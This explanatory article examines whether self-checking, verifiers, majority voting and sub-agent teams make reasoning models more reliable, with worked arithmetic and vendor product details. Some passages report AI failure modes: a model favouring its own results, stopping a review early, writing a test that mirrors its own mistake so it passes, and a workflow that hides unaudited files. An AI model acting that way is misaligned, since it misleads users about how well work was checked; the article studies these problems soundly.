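# Self-checking and sub-agents in reasoning models: does cross-checking make answers more reliable?

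## What does it mean for a model to check its answer, and how is reliability measured?

A language model is a program that answers a question by producing text piece by piece. This basic procedure does not compare the finished answer with anything else. In cross-checking, the system compares the answer with a second attempt or a second judgement before the user sees it. That second attempt or judgement can come from the same model, another model, an ordinary program or a source document. AI companies now build several kinds of cross-checking into their products, and users can pay for more of it. Whether this makes answers more reliable depends on the kind of cross-checking and on what "reliable" means, since the word can refer to several quite different things.

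### Tokens, context windows and test-time compute

Models read and write in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token, so a 3,000-word article is about 4,000 tokens. Companies charge by the token, and researchers use token counts as a rough measure of how much work a model did. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a second run on the same question can reach a different answer. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but even at zero, identical inputs may produce different outputs, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.

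The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it generates, including the response it is writing. For the Claude models, Anthropic's *Context windows* lists sizes of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. When a model checks its own work in the same window, the window still contains its earlier steps, including any mistakes. A fresh context is a separate window without those steps.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube". The reasoning model first tests a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the lines of the riddle, then settles on the coffee bean. The model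 without reasoning also goes through the riddle line by line, but only after giving its answer, and concludes that everything fits, so text that looks like a check can simply justify an answer already given.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for chains of thought. The company does not show users the raw text but bills them for it, and the text takes up room in the context window.

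All this is test-time compute, the computation a system does while answering a question rather than during training. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) adds the condition that the model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes three broad ways to use this compute: generating many separate responses in parallel, revising one response repeatedly, or reasoning longer before giving a single response. Any of these can include checking, but a model can also use the extra tokens only to work through the problem more slowly the first time.

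### Four ways to check one sum

Suppose a model is asked how many people can sit in a hall that has 14 rows of 23 seats, if 9 seats are broken. The correct answer is 322 minus 9, or 313. The model splits the multiplication into 280 plus 42, writes 312 by mistake, and arrives at 303.

The remedy that takes the least computation is for the model to go back over its steps within the same line of reasoning, where it either corrects the sum or repeats the 312. This is self-verification, a model's judgement of whether its own answer or step is correct. Some checks are more thorough than others. Adding 280 and 42 again could easily lead to the same mistake, while calculating the product another way (14 times 25 is 350, less 28 is 322) has a chance of exposing it.

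A model can also make several attempts and choose among them. Five runs might give 313, 303, 313, 331 and 313. A majority vote, also known as self-consistency, returns 313. Voting relies on right answers coinciding more often than wrong ones do, and doesn't involve inspecting the reasoning behind them. It also needs answers that can be compared for equality, which is easy for seat counts and hard for essays. Best-of-N instead has a verifier score each of the N attempts and returns the one with the highest score. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) traces majority voting to a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, and the ranking of candidates by trained verifiers to a 2021 paper by Cobbe and colleagues.

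A separate checker receives the question and the proposed answer, 303, and passes or rejects it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the answering model the "solver" and the checker the "verifier". The verifier can be the same model in a fresh context, where it doesn't see the faulty 312 but may still be prone to the same mistake. It can also be a different model or a calculator. Using a calculator makes the check external, because the evidence comes from outside the model.

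In the most elaborate arrangement, a lead agent divides the job among sub-agents, which are also model instances, each with a bounded task and its own context. One reads the seating plan and reports the number of seats, another counts the broken ones in the maintenance log, and a third reviews the subtraction. The lead agent then writes the final answer. Without the reviewer, the agents would divide the work but not check any of it. Delegation can also introduce new mistakes. If the lead agent passes on "14 rows of 32" instead of 14 rows of 23, the sub-agent can multiply correctly and still report 448 seats, which is 126 too many.

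These arrangements can add four things: computation, attempts, independence, and outside evidence. Re-reading adds computation, and voting adds both computation and attempts. A checker in a fresh context adds some independence, and a different model may add more. The calculator adds outside evidence. A team of sub-agents can add any or all of these, depending on its instructions, so a higher score for the team does not by itself show which addition caused the improvement.

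### The two errors of a verifier

A verifier makes an error when it passes a wrong answer (a miss) or rejects a right one (a false alarm). The counts below are invented and cover 100 answers, 60 of them right.

| | Verifier passes | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 (false alarms) | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 12 (misses) | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, 12 out of 40, or 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, 6 out of 60, or 10%. The share of rejections that are mistaken is a different quantity, 6 out of 34, or 18%, and it changes with the quality of the answers being checked.

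Judging a verifier requires both its false-alarm rate and its miss rate. A verifier could avoid all false alarms by passing every answer, or all misses by rejecting every answer, but it would be useless either way. A single accuracy figure doesn't help much either. This verifier judges 82 of the 100 answers correctly, and so would one with 18 misses and no false alarms, but the two would suit different jobs. How much a check helps depends on both rates and on how often the model is right to begin with.

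Statistical terms such as "false positive" can mean opposite errors in different papers. Lu and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests whether models can spot invented references, it means a valid reference that the model flags. A low false positive rate is good in both papers.

### What "reliable" can mean

The most common measure is average accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right on a single try. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that average accuracy cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random just as often.

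Two models can both average 80% accuracy but differ in how consistently they answer each question. Suppose Model A is always right on eight questions out of ten and always wrong on the other two, while Model B has an 80% chance of being right on each attempt at any question. If each model answers every question four times, Model A gets all four right on 80% of questions, and Model B does so on 41% (0.8⁴). Repeated attempts give Model B at least one right answer on 99.8% of questions, while Model A stays at 80%.

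The standard notation for this comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. Older work on code generation used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Yao and colleagues added pass^k, the chance that all k do. If a task gets n runs and c of them succeed, the estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

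where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One then averages over tasks. The first suits work where a single failure costs something, the second suits a search where one success is enough and somebody can recognise it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) runs each question six times and sets k at four. If a model is right on five of the six runs, its average is 83%. Its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four runs drawn from the six is right, is 100%, and its pass^4, the chance that all four are right, is one third. The paper also groups each question with three close variants and requires success on all sixteen tries, four per question. A model that is right on five of six runs for all four questions has a one in three chance on each, so its chance of passing the whole group is one third to the fourth power, or about 1%.

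A model can be consistent and still be wrong, as it would be if it answered 303 every time in the hall example. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over health records, separates cases where all runs agree on the correct verdict from cases where all runs agree on an incorrect one.

Reliability can also be measured as accuracy among the answers a model gives, leaving out questions where it abstains by declining to answer or saying it does not know. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish coverage (the share of questions answered) from risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). They compare a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. As a share of all questions asked, the first model gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% against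 8%) but also fewer right ones (4.95% against 72%). Neither comparison settles which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

Suppose the system withholds every answer that the verifier in the table rejects. Accuracy among the answers given rises from 60% to 82% (54 out of 66), but no answer has improved. The user gets no answer to the other 34 questions, of which the system had answered 28 wrong and 6 right. Now suppose the system retries those 34 questions instead, and 14 of the 28 wrong answers become right while one of the 6 right answers becomes wrong. Accuracy across all 100 questions then rises from 60% to 73%.

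| | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Accuracy among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Withhold rejected answers | 54 | 12 | 34 | 82% |
| Retry rejected answers | 73 | 27 | 0 | 73% |

Withholding ranks first by accuracy among answers given, but last by average accuracy over all 100 questions, below using no check at all. Zhang and colleagues calculate final errors as initial errors minus the net number corrected minus the number of wrong answers withheld. Withholding leaves 40 − 0 − 28 = 12 errors without correcting any, while the retry corrects a net 13 and leaves 40 − (14 − 1) − 0 = 27.

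*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, also measures abstention. It sorts responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its hallucination rate is the share of incorrect responses among all those that are not fully correct, which shows how often a model guesses when it does not have the answer. Withholding lowers this rate from 100% to 26% (12 out of 46). The retry delivers the most right answers but leaves the rate at 100%. Zhang and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which would be 12% for the withholding system. Hallucination rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

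Which system is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores systems using an adjustable threshold τ between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns zero, so the total is positive only if accuracy among the answers given exceeds τ. With τ at 0.5, the retry system does best, at 0.23 per question against 0.21 for withholding. At 0.8, only withholding scores above zero. At 0.9, which might suit questions about drug doses, all three systems score below zero, which is worse than never answering.

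### The same computation for a simpler method

The retry raised average accuracy from 60% to 73%, but the gain may not all be due to the verifier, because the system also used more tokens. If an attempt and a check each use 1,000 tokens, then with 34% of questions getting a second attempt, the average is 2,340 tokens per question, more than twice what a single attempt uses. A simpler method might also have raised accuracy with those extra tokens.

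A compute-matched comparison gives both methods about the same compute. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) divides the elaborate method's average token use by the simple method's, rounds up, runs the simple method that many times and takes a majority vote. Here the ratio is 2.34, so the plain model gets three attempts. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right on every question, and wrong attempts at a question always give the same wrong number, the vote is right 65% of the time. Voting alone therefore gains five of the 13 points, which leaves eight to attribute to the verifier. If the vote had reached 73%, the verifier would have added complexity without improving accuracy.

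The same problem is worse with sub-agents, because adding workers also adds tokens. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) deals with it by tuning a single agent until its token use per case is within 10% of the team's. Systems can also be compared by dollar cost, which can differ even when token counts are equal, because companies price input, cached and output tokens differently. *PACE* (2026), which tries to separate the effects of coordination from those of repeated sampling and longer thinking, treats comparisons that match a budget separately from those that audit the cost in dollars.

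Token use is hard to measure because the reasoning is often hidden. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) treats the counts that providers report as unreliable, and the visible text does not grow in proportion to the budget a researcher requests. The paper's main comparison therefore matches systems by requested budget. This method is reproducible, but two systems with the same budget may still use different numbers of tokens.

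## What do effort and multi-agent settings make a model do?

Users of reasoning models seldom set a token budget. They pick an effort level, a "pro" mode or a multi-agent option, and the company's system adjusts the work accordingly. Similar labels control different things at different companies. On Anthropic's Claude models, high effort makes one model think longer and use its tools more. On xAI's multi-agent model, the same setting raises the number of agents from four to 16.

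### Effort levels

OpenAI lists seven effort values for its models: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Some models accept only a few of them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Neither model accepts "none", so developers cannot turn reasoning off.

At the same effort level, the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Developers can see how many reasoning tokens a request used, but not how many of those were used for checking.

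OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the July launch post for the model family, says that max, the highest effort setting, gives the model more time than xhigh to "explore alternatives, run checks, and revise its approach". *Using GPT-5.6* recommends max for tasks that need "more exploration and verification". Because max increases both, a model that does better on a test at max than at xhigh may have caught a mistake, or it may have found a better method before making one.

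Anthropic has five effort levels, from low to max, and defines them more broadly. Anthropic's *Effort* applies the setting to every token in a response, including the visible text and tool calls as well as the thinking, and calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At higher effort, according to Anthropic, Claude thinks longer, makes more tool calls and checks more of its work, and it may redo what did not work before the user sees a first reply. At lower effort, it spends less time planning, exploring options and re-reading. Because the setting also affects tool calls, higher effort can bring in outside evidence. For example, a coding model at high effort may run a test that it would have skipped at low effort, and a better score would then be partly due to the test as well as the thinking.

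The same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking on different models, as it does on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Default levels also differ. Most Claude models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium, so a developer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting a level goes from high to medium. Anthropic lists sub-agents as a typical use for low effort, but warns that at low effort Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check in long agent prompts. A team of low-effort sub-agents could therefore do little checking even if it has many agents.

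More effort does not always help. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reports that high effort already provides most of the capability gain, that gains above it are uneven, and that max often adds only a little over xhigh. For the older Opus 4.7, it warns that max can lead to "overthinking" on some tasks with a structured output. Anthropic describes one failure in which the model reaches a correct answer, keeps verifying it, and then switches to a wrong one, after what the previous section called a false alarm.

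Similarly, Izzy Miller of the data company Hex says in OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT-5.6* (2026) that low effort gave Hex its best results, because the model recognised when data was missing and did not follow bad leads. This is one customer's experience in a company's marketing, and Anthropic does not say how often the problem it warns about occurs. Independent experiments with longer thinking give a better idea of how common it is.

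### Pro mode

OpenAI's pro mode, available for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, is separate from the effort setting. A developer can combine it with any effort level the model supports. On GPT-5.6, effort defaults to medium in both standard and pro modes.

OpenAI is much vaguer about what pro mode does, saying only that it puts "more model work" into a request and still returns one answer. According to the company, this can make answers to hard tasks more reliable, but it takes longer and uses more tokens, which OpenAI bills at the model's normal rates. The description could fit a longer chain of thought, several attempts with a choice among them, a separate reviewer, or some mixture. Pro mode may make several attempts, since the usage report adds up the tokens from all the work behind the answer and OpenAI tells developers they don't need to request several candidate answers. Neither detail is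 conclusive, so a gain from pro mode is weak evidence about the effect of checking.

A developer can still measure whether pro mode is worth paying for. OpenAI recommends running standard and pro modes on the same tasks, initially at the same effort, and recording success, tokens, waiting time and cost. This test doesn't show whether pro mode beats simply repeating the task, which would require comparing the two with equal compute.

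### OpenAI's multi-agent interface

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced its "ultra" setting as a way to use sub-agents "to accelerate complex work". By default it runs four agents in parallel. At the July launch, subscribers on the Plus plan and above could use it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but only Pro and Enterprise users could use it in ChatGPT Work. Developers can build something similar with Multi-agent, a beta feature that OpenAI says works the same way as ultra in ChatGPT.

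In an example from OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a developer submits a pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) and asks three agents to review it. One looks for incorrect behaviour, another for security problems, and the third for missing tests. The developer also asks the system to reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings and return a review ordered by priority.

The lead agent, which OpenAI calls the root agent, spawns three sub-agents and gives each an initial task. They run on the same model as the lead agent, each in its own context, and can work at the same time. The lead agent then waits for updates in its mailbox. Suppose the security agent reports that a new function lets any user download any invoice, while the correctness agent mentions a permission check elsewhere in the code. The lead agent can tell the security agent about the check in a message, which is queued without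 starting new work, or it can start new work by assigning a follow-up task. If the testing agent has moved on to files outside the change, the lead agent can interrupt it without deleting its context. It can also list all the agents with their status and latest task. Once it has the reports, the lead agent writes the review, and OpenAI's sample program discards everything else.

This setup checks the programmer's code from three angles, but it may not check the reviewers' findings. If the security agent invents a flaw, no other agent is assigned to test it. The lead agent might notice a conflict and follow it up, as in the invoice case, or it might copy the finding into the review. The sample request also gives the agents no tools, so they can read the change but cannot run it. If a developer adds a tool for running tests, every agent can use it, which would allow an external check.

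By default, three sub-agents can be active at once. With the lead agent, that makes four, the same number as in ultra. Sub-agents can spawn their own sub-agents, and the limit covers the whole tree. There is no fixed limit on the tree's depth or the total number of agents in a run.

Turning on the multi-agent feature lets the lead agent delegate but does not require it to. OpenAI suggests one instruction that tells the model not to spawn sub-agents unless the user asks, and another that encourages it to spawn them whenever parallel work would help. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that followed GPT-5.6 Sol, may delegate less often than a developer wants. Two requests with identical settings can therefore produce different sets of sub-agents, or none. An experiment that only switches the feature on and off measures the effect of having the option to delegate.

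OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends directly on the one before, the task is short, several agents would compete to change the same resource, or the developer needs a fixed order of execution. This advice is about dividing work. A long proof is hard to divide among agents because each step needs the previous one, but a separate reviewer could still read the finished proof.

### Anthropic's dynamic workflows

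*A harness for every task* (2026), a post by two Anthropic engineers, gives a reason to use separate reviewers: Claude has a "self-preferential bias", a tendency to prefer its own results, especially when asked to verify or judge them. The post does not measure this bias. If Claude has it, the model is likely to approve its own wrong answers when it rereads them at high effort. The post also lists two other problems with long work in a single context window. Claude may stop early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review, and it may gradually lose track of the original goal.

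Anthropic's remedy is to give the jobs to separate Claude sub-agents. Its coding tool, Claude Code, can do this through a dynamic workflow, which Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* defines as a JavaScript program that coordinates many sub-agents. Claude writes the program for the task, and a separate system runs it. OpenAI's lead agent chooses its next action as it goes, so it can skip a useful review. In a workflow, the code sets the order of work, so if it calls for a review of every finding, the system starts one for each.

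The engineers describe several patterns for such programs. In "adversarial verification", a second agent uses a list of criteria to look for faults in each working agent's output. In a "tournament", several agents attempt the same task in different ways, and a judging agent compares the results in pairs until one is left. This is a form of best-of-N selection that uses comparisons instead of scores, and the engineers consider comparisons more reliable. For finding the cause of a failure, they suggest that separate agents each form theories from a different source, such as the logs, the files or the data. A panel of agents then tries to confirm or refute each theory.

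These patterns differ in how much independence they add. A reviewer in a fresh context may still share the first agent's blind spots, while agents that start from different evidence are more likely to disagree when one of them is wrong. A fresh context should help a good deal if Claude favours an answer because its own argument for it is still in the window. It should help less if Claude simply finds the kind of argument it writes convincing, because another instance of Claude will probably find it convincing too. Anthropic's post does not distinguish between these two possible sources of bias.

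A workflow also runs only the checks written into its program. The sample program in Anthropic's documentation audits a website's code for missing login checks. One agent lists the files, a separate agent audits each one, and the program returns the findings without anyone reviewing them. If an agent fails, the program's last line removes its empty result, so the output doesn't show that the file was never audited. A user who wants a second opinion has to ask for it, as one of Anthropic's example prompts does by telling Claude to "adversarially verify each finding before reporting it".

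Claude Code's built-in research workflow, `/deep-research`, handles missing checks better. It sends agents to search the web from several angles, compares the sources they find, holds a vote on each claim and removes the claims that fail. If a technical fault prevents the checking agents from examining a claim, the report lists it as unverified rather than refuted.

Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a more demanding procedure, in which agents work on a problem independently, others try to refute their findings, and the run continues "until the answers converge". This is a practical stopping rule, but agents that share a mistake can converge on a wrong answer.

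Anthropic's main example is a translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Hundreds of agents wrote the new version, with two reviewers for each file, and another workflow then kept fixing the code until it built and its tests ran clean. Eleven days after the first changes, the new version had about 750,000 lines of Rust and passed 99.8% of the existing tests. This is good evidence that such a system can finish a very large job, but only weak evidence that the reviewers helped, because the tests also caught mistakes and Anthropic reports no run without reviewers for comparison.

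By default, a workflow can run up to 16 agents at once and 1,000 in total. Claude normally aims for fewer than ten, and the system shows a warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 or is on course to pass 1.5 million tokens. The ultracode setting in Claude Code's effort menu makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task, so one request may lead to separate workflows for understanding the code, changing it and verifying the change. Even within one company's menu, then, "effort" can mean either a single model working harder or a group of agents.

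### Grok's agents and Google's Deep Think

xAI sells its multi-agent system as a separate model, grok-4.20-multi-agent. As xAI's *Multi Agent* described it in June 2026, the feature was still in beta and offered two sizes. Low or medium effort gives four agents, and high or xhigh gives 16. The agents search, analyse and discuss the question, and a leader writes the answer. xAI mentions that they cross-reference findings, but the user sees only the leader's tool calls and final response, and the other agents' work stays encrypted. Someone who receives a wrong answer cannot see whether another agent objected to it. xAI bills for the tokens of all the agents.

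The agents can work with or without search tools. Without search, they have only what the model already knows, so 16 agents may all repeat the same false belief. Search lets one agent find a page that contradicts another agent's answer. The larger team can also open more pages, so a comparison of the two team sizes would have to control for that.

xAI gives no hallucination or accuracy figure in its account of Grok 4.20's multi-agent model, although a widely repeated claim holds that the agents cut hallucinations by 65%. People also cite a 78% non-hallucination rate for Grok 4.20 from Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind AA-Omniscience. A score listed for "Grok 4.20" may come from a single model, because the multi-agent system has its own model name. To credit the agents, the multi-agent system would have to score higher than a single Grok 4.20 on the same questions. Even then, the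 agents might only have abstained more often.

Google's Deep Think mode for its Gemini models generates many ideas in parallel instead of assigning roles. When Google released it in the Gemini app in August 2025, it said the model considers these ideas together and can revise or combine them before answering. This differs from a majority vote, which doesn't use the content of the attempts. A higher Deep Think score may therefore come from having more ideas, choosing better among them, or combining two incomplete ones.

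### What the scores for ultra can show

OpenAI's July launch post compares GPT-5.6 Sol with Sol Ultra, the same model in the four-agent setting, on three tests. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model must complete tasks on a computer's command line. In BrowseComp, it must find obscure facts on the web, and in SEC-Bench Pro, it must produce working demonstrations of security flaws in complex software. The last column is calculated from OpenAI's scores.

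| Test | Sol | Sol Ultra | Gain in points | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 3.1 | 28% |
| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 92.2% | 1.8 | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 74.3% | 3.1 | 11% |

The scores all improve, and on Terminal-Bench the four agents eliminate more than a quarter of the remaining failures. That is a real improvement for a user who cares about the result and not the cost, but it is easy to mistake for an improvement in the model. For example, the text of OpenAI's post credits GPT-5.6 Sol with 92.2% on BrowseComp, but the post's table lists that score under Sol Ultra.

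The comparison did not hold token use equal, so one agent using the same total number of tokens might have gained as much, less, or nothing. OpenAI presents ultra as using more tokens to get better and faster results. Its post emphasises how score relates to waiting time. This favours parallel work, because agents working side by side add to the cost without adding much to the wait. OpenAI estimates waiting time by simulation and counts only the lead agent's time, whereas its token and cost totals include all the agents.

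The scores also don't separate the effect of checking from the effect of extra attempts. Four agents can search more of the web than one, which helps on BrowseComp even if they never read each other's findings. On SEC-Bench Pro, an agent that can run its own demonstration can often tell whether it worked, so several attempts help as long as one succeeds. A better experiment would give every system the same number of tokens and compare one agent working longer, four agents working separately with a simple rule for choosing an answer, and a team in which some agents only review. Independent researchers have run comparisons closer to this one on other systems.

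Other changes to the set-up can matter more than the number of agents. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September launch post for its next flagship, lists plain GPT-5.6 Sol at 79.1% on SEC-Bench Pro. That is 7.9 points above its July score and 4.8 points above the July score for Ultra. The September table reports the best score at any effort level. Whatever caused the increase, it was more than twice as large as the gain from four agents.

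OpenAI reports a much larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% in the standard set-up and 38.3% when the system let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. The higher-scoring run used about a sixth as many output tokens.

Ultra compares better on BrowseComp. Four agents of the older model reached 92.2% in July, slightly above the 91.5% that GPT-6 Astra scored in September. A team of agents can therefore provide some of a new model's gain before its release, at least on a test that rewards wide searching. But newer models can also do more for the same money. According to OpenAI's November figures, as Rojas reports them, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

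### When another check adds nothing

OpenAI and Anthropic advise against checking everything. Anthropic's engineers say most ordinary coding tasks "do not need a panel of 5 reviewers". OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra tends to test its code thoroughly and can run broader tests than a small task needs. It offers developers an instruction for the model to run the tests appropriate to a change, and to repeat or widen them only after new changes, failures or unresolved concerns.

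The same instruction tells the model not to write tests for minor, reversible changes when the tests would only mirror the code. Suppose a programmer asks for a green button and the model mistakenly makes it blue, then writes a test that the button is blue. The test passes because it repeats the error. It uses tokens and looks like an external check, but it contains no information about what the programmer wanted.

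Rerunning a test is equally uninformative if the program behaves the same way every time, but it can reveal faults that appear at random. One of Anthropic's example prompts concerns a test that fails in about one run out of 50. If the runs are independent, 50 runs have only a 64% chance of showing the fault at least once, and reaching 95% takes 149 runs.

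## When can a fallible check improve an answer?

The case for cross-checking often starts from the claim that judging an answer is easier than producing one. In Sudoku, for example, the player has to fill a grid so that every row, column and box contains each number exactly once. Finding the solution can take a lot of trial and error, but checking a finished nine-by-nine grid takes only 27 short inspections, one for each row, column and box, plus a check that the printed clues are unchanged. With every known method, the work of solving grows much faster than the work of checking as grids get larger.

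Checking an answer again doesn't help when the model never learned the relevant fact, unless it consults a source. Suppose a user asks when a village post office opened and the model answers 14 March 1887. Nothing about the date shows whether it is right, and a model that never learned the correct date can neither produce it nor recognise it.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much judging adds to producing. A generator writes many answers to each question, a verifier scores them, and the system keeps those with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the average quality of the answers after this filtering, minus their average quality before it:

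gap(G, V) = J(G filtered by V) − J(G)

G is the generator, V is the verifier, and J is average quality, which is the same as accuracy when every answer is either right or wrong. G and V can be the same model. If 40% of the generator's answers are right, and 55% of those the verifier keeps are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap is zero if the verifier's scores are unrelated to correctness, and negative if it tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

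Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from models of several sizes. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, was right 8.8% of the time, and filtering its own answers added 17 points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, although a few lines of code could have checked the answers. An easily checked task therefore helps only if the model can do the checking. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, filtering added less than one point at every size, even though the largest model answered 41% correctly.

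Models can sometimes recognise a fact that they cannot recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that as exposure to a fact increased, the models first learned to recognise it and later to state it as well. Real facts followed the same pattern. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at low effort was right half the time, but when shown scores to check, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones. Models never fully reached the stage of both recognising and stating winning lottery numbers, which few people write about. The post office date probably belongs with the lottery numbers.

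A positive gap means the verifier has some useful information. How much the final answer improves depends on what the system does when the verifier rejects something.

### Revising rejected answers

Suppose a model answers a question, a verifier judges the answer, and the model revises it if the verifier rejects it. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, m the verifier's miss rate, and f its false alarm rate. Let r be the chance that revision corrects a rejected wrong answer, and h the chance that it makes a rejected right answer wrong.

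The system loses a right answer when the verifier raises a false alarm and the revision then spoils the answer, which happens on a·f·h of all questions. It gains one when the verifier catches a wrong answer and the revision repairs it, which happens on (1 − a)(1 − m)·r. So:

new accuracy = a − a·f·h + (1 − a)(1 − m)·r

The table shows an example with 1,000 questions answered by a weaker and a stronger model. The verifier misses half of the wrong answers (m = 0.5) and rejects 5% of the right ones (f = 0.05). Revision then corrects half of the rejected wrong answers (r = 0.5) and spoils half of the rejected right ones (h = 0.5).

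| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 600 | 950 |
| Right answers spoiled | 15 | 24 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 100 | 12 or 13 |
| Accuracy before | 60% | 95% |
| Accuracy after | 68.5% | 93.9% |

The same check helps the weaker model and harms the stronger one. The stronger model starts with 950 right answers and only 50 wrong ones, so even a low false alarm rate makes it lose more right answers than the check corrects.

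The two effects cancel when a/(1 − a) = (1 − m)r / (f·h). Here the right-hand side is 10, so the break-even accuracy is 10/11, or about 90.9%. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, combines the four rates into two. The correction rate, (1 − m)r, is the share of wrong answers that end up right, and the corruption rate, f·h, is the share of right answers that end up wrong. Checking helps only if the correction rate is more than three times the corruption rate at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. In the example, the verifier's false alarm rate would have to be below 2.6% for the stronger model to gain, and below about 0.5% for a model with 99% accuracy.

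A better model therefore needs a more precise verifier, one whose rejections are less often mistaken. In the example, 13% of the weaker model's rejected answers are right, compared with 66% of the stronger model's. Revision there is as likely to make a right answer wrong as to make a wrong answer right, so it improves accuracy only if fewer than half of the rejected answers are right.

Real models show the same effect. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had models answer a question and then reconsider it without new evidence. On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. On yes-or-no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers, but it changed only 5% of its right ones. Yet the small model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points while the large model's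 fell by 1.1, because the small model started at 17% and the large one at 89%. The net change in accuracy alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the small model revised more carefully.

Comparing accuracy before and after a check also only partly shows how often the check repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. In a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's score on 200 maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. Reitich points out that GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers to repair, so it must have spoiled between eight and 17 right ones, but it could have repaired anywhere from none to all nine. When the experimenters let the model revise only answers they knew to be wrong, its score rose to 195. It couldn't spoil any right answers this time, so it must have repaired exactly four wrong ones.

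Repeating the procedure does not remove the break-even point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that if the correction and corruption rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards a fixed value that does not depend on where it started:

final accuracy = correction rate / (correction rate + corruption rate)

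In the example, the fixed value is 0.25/0.275, again 90.9%. The weaker model rises from 60% to 68.5%, then 74.7%, and reaches about 85% after five rounds, while the stronger one falls from 95% to about 92%. Yang and colleagues found that this curve fitted five rounds of revision well on eight models and eight sets of questions. If the rates hold steady, extra rounds can help a model that starts below the fixed value, but they lower the accuracy of one that starts above it.

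### Drawing again until the verifier accepts

The system can also throw a rejected answer away and let the model start afresh, repeating this until the verifier accepts something. On each attempt, the verifier accepts a right answer with probability a(1 − f) and a wrong one with probability (1 − a)m. Otherwise the system tries again under the same conditions, so only the ratio between these two probabilities matters:

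accuracy of accepted answers = a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)m]

If a model has a 50% chance of being right on every question, a check with a false alarm rate (f) of 10% and a miss rate (m) of 30% raises that chance to 75%. Each check multiplies the odds of a right answer by (1 − f)/m, which is 3 here, so odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1.

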